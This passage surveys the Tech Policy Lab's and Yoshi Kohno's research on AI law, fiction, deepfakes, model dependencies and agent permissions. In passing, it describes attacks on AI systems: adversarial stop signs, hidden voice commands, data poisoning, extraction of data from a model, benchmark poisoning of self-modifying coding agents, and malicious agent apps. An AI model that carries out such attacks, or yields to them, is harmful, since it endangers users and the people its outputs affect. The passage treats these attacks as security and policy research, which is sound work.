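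### Is tricking a robot hacking?

In *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?*, Calo, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) asked whether US anti-hacking law covers putting stickers on a sign, a question that breaking into a car's computers does not raise. Kohno, Fernandes and David O'Hair, a law student, were co-authors. Unlike the city report, this was Lab work on which Kohno and Calo collaborated directly. The *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* published a later version in 2019.

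The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main US anti-hacking law, punishes people who access a computer without authorization or go beyond the access they have. It also punishes anyone who intentionally damages a computer without authorization by sending a "program, information, code, or command." Someone who alters a stop sign doesn't log in to anything. The car's camera works normally and its software runs as designed, but the car misidentifies the sign.

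Earlier court decisions point both ways. One court applied the law to a man who jammed a police radio system, treating his radio signal as a transmission. Another refused to apply it to a gambler who found a sequence of buttons that made a video poker machine pay out, because the gambler had not bypassed any security. Calo and colleagues tested the law on five hypothetical cases.

| Case | Why it might be hacking | Why it might not be |
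|---|---|---|
| An abuser hides a voice command in a TV ad, and an ex-partner's device posts the ex-partner's location | The ad sends a command that leads to harm | Voice control is an authorized way to use the device |
| The founder of a driverless car company alters stop signs near a rival's plant, and someone is injured | The sign sends false information to the car | Changing what a camera sees is hardly sending code |
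| A shoplifter wears makeup that makes face recognition identify someone else | The face sends false information to the camera | People may put makeup on their own faces |
| Teenagers teach a credit-scoring system that skateboarders are cautious, and one gets a loan | They planted a hidden flaw in the system | They used its public rating feature as offered |
| An employee questions a drug-dosing model until it reveals patients' data | The result is the same as stealing the data | The employee had permission to use the model |

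The second and third cases show why the uncertainty matters. Most people would want to punish the founder, and a judge worried about public safety could easily interpret the law broadly enough to do so. But the same reasoning could apply to someone who wears makeup to protect their privacy from face recognition. Physical harm doesn't reliably distinguish the cases, because a tricked car may not crash. For some government computers, the law doesn't require harm, so a traveler who tried to avoid airport cameras could be at legal risk.

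Calo and colleagues also worried that a broad reading of the law could discourage people from testing whether AI systems are safe, because the law has no exception for research. A narrow reading, they thought, could let companies off too lightly. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies with poor security, but if tricking a system does not count as hacking, a company might feel little pressure to make its products hard to fool.

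They therefore recommended clarifying the law to limit prosecutors' discretion, exempting research into the resilience of AI, and giving companies incentives to build systems that are harder to trick. They acknowledged some tension between treating tricking as a security problem for companies and being wary of treating it as hacking in court. They answered that the commission could make poor resistance to known tricks a separate kind of unfair practice. This seems reasonable, although it leaves open how much resistance is enough when, as they noted, no defense had yet worked. There is also less need to stretch anti-hacking law in some cases, since altering a stop sign and shoplifting are already illegal whether or not a computer is involved.

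In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that people who are allowed to obtain information do not exceed their authorized access merely by using it for an improper purpose. The ruling makes it harder to prosecute the employee with the dosing model, but it has little bearing on the stop sign, which depends on the separate rule about causing damage. In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. Companies can still sue, and the department can change its policy, so researchers have less protection than they would under the exemption that Calo and colleagues wanted.

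## Artificial intelligence: stories, law and risk studies, 2016 to 2026

In May 2016 the Lab and the university's law school hosted a White House workshop on artificial intelligence, the first of four the Obama administration held around the country. The Lab says the speakers included Ed Felten, then a deputy chief technology officer at the White House, and Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI. It does not name Kohno as a speaker.

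Calo wrote much of the Lab's early work on AI and robots. His sole-authored paper *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission* (2014) proposed a new federal body to deal with advances in robotics. The Lab points out that a law passed in 2020 led to a national advisory committee on AI. The paper came before the law, but that does not show that it influenced the law.

In *Regulating Bot Speech* (2019), Madeline Lamo and Calo warned that proposed laws to regulate bots, which are automated accounts and other software agents, could conflict with the First Amendment and curtail a new form of expression. The Lab writes that their work "appears to have resulted in changes" to California's 2018 bill on disclosure by bots. The article came out a year after the bill, so any influence must have come from an earlier draft or from conversations. Kohno did not co-write the article.

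### Telling Stories

Kohno had a larger part in the Lab's next AI project, a book of short stories. It began in August 2018 at a three-day meeting in Seattle for experts from five continents in ethics, political science, art, policy and technology. Each participant wrote a story about AI set in their own culture, according to the Tech Policy Lab's *Global Summit* (2018). The group then worked on the stories together, looking at the technology, the culture and the policy questions. Three invited artists illustrated the stories.

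The Lab published 19 of the stories in 2020 as *Telling Stories*, edited by Calo, Friedman, Kohno, Hannah Almeter and Nick Logler. Each of the three directors also contributed a story, and Kohno's is "Lost Knowledge? Forbidden Knowledge?" The contents page also lists writers from Rwanda, Sri Lanka, Iran and Chile, as well as employees of Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese company Tencent.

In the Tech Policy Lab's *2021 Biennial Report*, the directors wrote that conversations with policymakers had convinced them that stories were vital in helping people understand technology policy. The Lab also favored stories because they can contradict each other without one having to be wrong. Its example was the proverbs "out of sight, out of mind" and "absence makes the heart grow fonder". This makes stories suitable for a subject on which people from different cultures want different things.

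Dennys Antonialli, who then ran a Brazilian think tank on internet law, wrote "United States of Brazil" about a man who has lived in the United States for twenty years. An AI assistant plans his diet and books his meals. His self-driving car is never late, and his smartwatch stops him from getting drunk with his colleagues. He misses Brazil, where people turn up late, get caught in the rain and enjoy themselves anyway. When he lands in São Paulo, everyone is wearing the same watch. There are no lines, nobody is drunk, and the place no longer feels like home.

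Nobody in the story breaks a law or gets hurt, and the technology works perfectly. In a note after the story, Antonialli explains the concern behind it, which is that AI may carry the values of the richer countries that develop it into countries such as Brazil. A reviewer looking for malfunctions or attackers would find none, but the story might at least prompt a policymaker to ask whose habits a product is designed around.

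It is unclear whether any policymaker has done so. The Lab sent the book to many members of Congress and to leaders of technology companies, but its reports do not mention any decision that the stories changed. There is better evidence that teachers use it. In Lane Community College's *Culturally Responsive AI in a Writing Class*, an instructor describes students reading the stories and then writing their own "cautionary tales" about what people might gain and lose from AI.

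Kohno had been trying something similar with computer security students since 2010. He asked them to invent a fictional world and put a technology in it, so that they would have to think about both a computer system's flaws and the society around it. He published a short paper on the exercise in 2011.

Kohno's novella *Our Reality* (2021) is set in 2034, after two pandemics, when people can do almost everything through mixed reality, which blends the physical and digital worlds. The main character is a 16-year-old Black student who lives entirely online, in a society where racism persists in people and technology. In introducing the novella, Kohno asks what it would mean for a technology to be racist, and how flawed people could make a just one. He wrote a companion document on the research behind the story and offered free copies to teachers. The Lab includes the novella in its storytelling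 work, but Kohno wrote it alone.

Kohno has kept writing fiction, much of it for a column in *IEEE Security & Privacy Magazine*. In one story, a medieval shoemaker enchants shoes to follow customers who handled them but didn't buy them, much as online advertisements follow shoppers. In another, published elsewhere, glowing plants fool the cameras of automated vehicles, an idea close to his research on stop signs. A story from early 2026 is about AI companions and their terms of service.

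### What US law does not reach

Kohno also used imagined futures in legal research. In *Safeguarding human values*, Cheong, Caliskan and Kohno (2024) asked whether US law could deal with harms from generative AI, systems that produce text, images and other content. This is a Lab publication, and its authors came from the Lab's three founding fields. Inyoung Cheong was a doctoral student in law whose committee Kohno chaired, and Aylin Caliskan studies bias in AI at the Information School.

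They began with a form of threat modelling. Ten experts in computer security, machine learning, language processing and law, including Cheong and Kohno, met to list possible uses of AI, the people each use would affect, the data it would need, and its good and bad effects. The authors turned the results into five scenarios. Cheong then worked out how a judge or lawyer would probably assess each one, and three outside legal experts commented on the analysis.

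| Scenario | Who might sue | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Only rich school districts can afford an AI tutor, and their students pull far ahead | Students in poorer districts | The Constitution does not guarantee equal schooling |
| A free AI tutor quietly turns students against LGBTQ people, and some students attack a parade | The people attacked | They must prove that the tutor's design caused the violence |
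| Online communities train a writing tool on their own posts, and it insults particular people and exposes private details | The people targeted | Defamation claims depend partly on the company's precautions, and privacy claims on the state |
| A user becomes obsessed with an AI replica of a former partner and self-harms | The user | A claim over a defective product might work, but the cause is hard to prove |
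| A later version offers sex with the replica, without the former partner's knowledge | The former partner | Privacy and deepfake laws might help, but only in some states |

The gaps have several causes. Constitutional rights mostly restrain governments, so the people attacked in the second scenario cannot use them against a private company. Civil rights laws bind private companies, but only in certain settings, such as restaurants and workplaces. Defamation law protects identifiable people or very small groups, and one court put the limit at fewer than 25. Product liability usually requires a physical injury, and an injured person may be unable to find out how an AI system contributed to it.

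These were also the more hopeful assessments. Cheong and colleagues assumed that AI companies would not have the protection of Section 230, a 1996 law that shields online services from most lawsuits over what their users post. They thought the law should not apply, because a generative system composes its own content, but they expected courts to take years to settle the question.

They found that narrow laws worked best. Illinois requires companies to get consent before collecting data such as face or voice measurements, and California lets people sue over sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings). Under laws like these, a victim does not have to show how much harm the technology did or how it happened, but each law applies only in its own state.

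Cheong and colleagues proposed changes of three kinds:

- **Rights.** Congress could create new legal rights, as it did with civil rights laws in the 1960s. More ambitiously, constitutional rights could cover access to things such as education, and could apply to powerful companies as well as governments.
- **Safety rules.** Regulators could set standards, approve some systems before release and audit them afterwards.
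- **Liability.** Courts and legislatures could adapt the rules on who pays for harm to cases in which people and AI systems both contribute to it.

The second scenario shows why free speech is the most serious objection. Its tutor encourages an opinion without defaming anyone, and a law against that would let officials or juries decide which opinions a tutor may encourage. A later government could use the same law against a tutor that supported gay marriage. Lamo and Calo had given a similar warning about bots in the Lab's earlier work.

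Cheong and colleagues acknowledged this tension, and noted that in 1997 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on indecent online material as too broad and vague. They also acknowledged the worry that early regulation could slow innovation or serve the companies it was meant to control. They replied that large companies can now limit people's freedom too, by watching them and shaping what they think, and that voters have no say over those companies. This is a good argument for some regulation, but it leaves open how a court would tell manipulation from persuasion. The narrower laws they praised avoid most of this difficulty, because a judge can decide whether someone consented to a sexual deepfake without ruling on anybody's opinions.

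Cheong, Caliskan and Kohno stressed in a summary of their 2023 draft, *Is the U.S. Legal System Ready for AI's Challenges to Human Values?*, that all five scenarios were invented. The scenarios can show where the law has gaps, but not how often those gaps will affect people. The fourth scenario soon had a real counterpart. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability suit to go ahead against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over the suicide of a 14-year-old who had become attached to one of its characters. The judge was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

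### Sexual images made without consent

The fifth scenario was also close to reality, as people were already using AI to make sexual images of classmates, coworkers and strangers. Kohno and several groups of colleagues studied what the public thought of this and how the tools worked.

For a 2024 paper that the Lab lists among its publications, Natalie Grace Brigham, Miranda Wei, Kohno and Elissa Redmiles surveyed 315 people in the United States. They asked how respondents would feel if someone made a deepfake of them without their consent, including one that showed them in a sexual act. Respondents strongly opposed making such images and opposed sharing them even more. Some were more accepting of seeking them out. Answers also varied with the respondent's gender and relationship to the imagined creator. The cases were hypothetical, so the survey did not measure the harm that victims suffer.

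In the second study, from 2025, Cassidy Gibson, Daniel Olszewski and colleagues, including Brigham and Kohno, examined 20 popular and easy-to-find "nudification" websites, which turn an ordinary photograph of a clothed person into a nude one. Most openly advertised undressing women in particular. Some also offered to show the person in sexual positions. The sites took payment through credit cards and cryptocurrencies, among other methods. This is useful to policymakers because a payment company may be able to cut off a site whose owners are hard to find or prosecute.

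Kohno did this work with others, not as a Lab project, although Brigham belonged to both the Lab and Kohno's security group. The work was runner-up for the Internet Defense Prize, an award for security research. "We're utterly ill-prepared to deal with something like this...", another 2025 paper listed in Kohno's *Scientific / Technical Articles, Papers, and Reports*, covers teachers' views on students who make such images.

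The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. It also gave online platforms a year to set up a system for removing such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The law therefore covers sharing, which the survey's respondents opposed most. It does not criminalize creating an image and keeping it private, or running a website that produces such images for customers.

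### AI entanglement and model maps

A nudification site can adapt an AI model that somebody else released instead of building its own. Developers throughout the industry commonly adjust existing models, train new models on the output of older ones, or use one model to choose the data for another. In 2026 Kohno and colleagues in computer science and law named the resulting web of dependencies "AI entanglement". They also introduced model maps, a framework for tracing the earlier models that contributed to a given model.

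An earlier study by Hong, Agnew, Kohno and Morgenstern (2024) provides an example of how a flaw can pass between models. It concerned CLIP, a model from OpenAI that scores how well a caption matches an image. Developers use it to clean up huge collections of images from the web:

1. CLIP scores every image and its caption.
2. The developers keep the pairs with high scores and discard the rest.
3. They train a new model on what is left.

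The researchers found that this filter discarded data relating to LGBTQ people, older women and younger men at higher rates. Some of these groups were already underrepresented. A new model trained on the remaining data would learn less about them, even though it contained no part of CLIP. Its developers might not discover why by inspecting the model, so they would need a record of how the training data had been chosen.

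A regulator has a similar problem on a larger scale. When Fiat Chrysler recalled vehicles after the Jeep attack, it knew which ones had the vulnerable system. If someone finds a dangerous flaw in a widely used AI model, there may be no equivalent list of the products that depend on it. With a map, a regulator could identify which developers to warn and which systems to test first. It could also check whether two products that seem independent derive from the same model, which matters if, for example, a hospital uses one as a backup for the other.

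A map would depend on developers knowing and disclosing what they used, and many have commercial reasons not to disclose it. A shared ancestor also does not prove a shared flaw, because later training can remove a problem or add a new one.

Kohno and colleagues have also considered how an attacker could exploit these dependencies. Developers want high scores on benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models, so an attacker could publish a benchmark containing harmful material and wait for developers to train on it. In 2026 the researchers asked whether this attack could contaminate coding agents that modify themselves. The Lab's most recent full list of publications, from 2025, predates this work.

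### Permissions for AI agents

An AI agent carries out tasks for its user, such as booking a trip, and often needs access to email, files or other apps. Kohno also worked with colleagues outside the Lab's own projects on the security of these systems, starting with a study of the plugins that connected ChatGPT to other companies' services. In 2025 he and others presented IsolateGPT, a design that runs each app separately and controls how the apps communicate. Without that separation, a malicious travel app might be able to read data that a banking app had sent to the agent.

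Even when apps are separated, someone has to decide what each one may do. In 2026 the researchers studied the user's part in granting permissions by building Janus, a system for analyzing how different ways of managing permissions work with different kinds of user behavior. For example, a system that asks before every action may protect a careful user but do little for someone who always clicks "allow".

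Other work from 2026 considered how an abusive partner could use agents to monitor or control someone. A permission screen offers little protection if the abuser sets it up.

### Changes of directors

Caliskan became a co-director of the Lab in January 2024, shortly before *Safeguarding human values* came out. By 2025 the Lab listed Friedman as co-director emeritus. Kohno left the University of Washington that year for Georgetown University, where he holds a chair in computer science, ethics and society. In *Renowned computer scientist Yoshi Kohno appointed McDevitt Chair in Computer Science*, from the Center for Digital Ethics, he said that AI companies seemed to be asking what they could do, when a more important question was "What should we not do?"

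It is slightly unclear how the move affected his position at the Lab. Kohno says he was a co-director at the University of Washington from 2014 to 2025, but he also describes himself as a current co-director. In November 2026, the Tech Policy Lab's staff page listed him with Calo, Caliskan and Friedman without giving any of them a director's title. The page was out of date, since it still listed him as a professor at Washington.

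On September 29, 2026, the Tech Policy Lab called him "Co-Director Yoshi Kohno" in *TPL in the Media*, in an item about a study by researchers at both universities, which found that misleading AI summaries can distort people's memories. Georgetown also said that he co-directs the Lab when it announced his appointment. Most likely, his Washington professorship ended in 2025 and he has continued as co-director from Georgetown. He remains an affiliate professor in Washington's computer science school, but the Lab no longer has a co-director whose main post is in that school.
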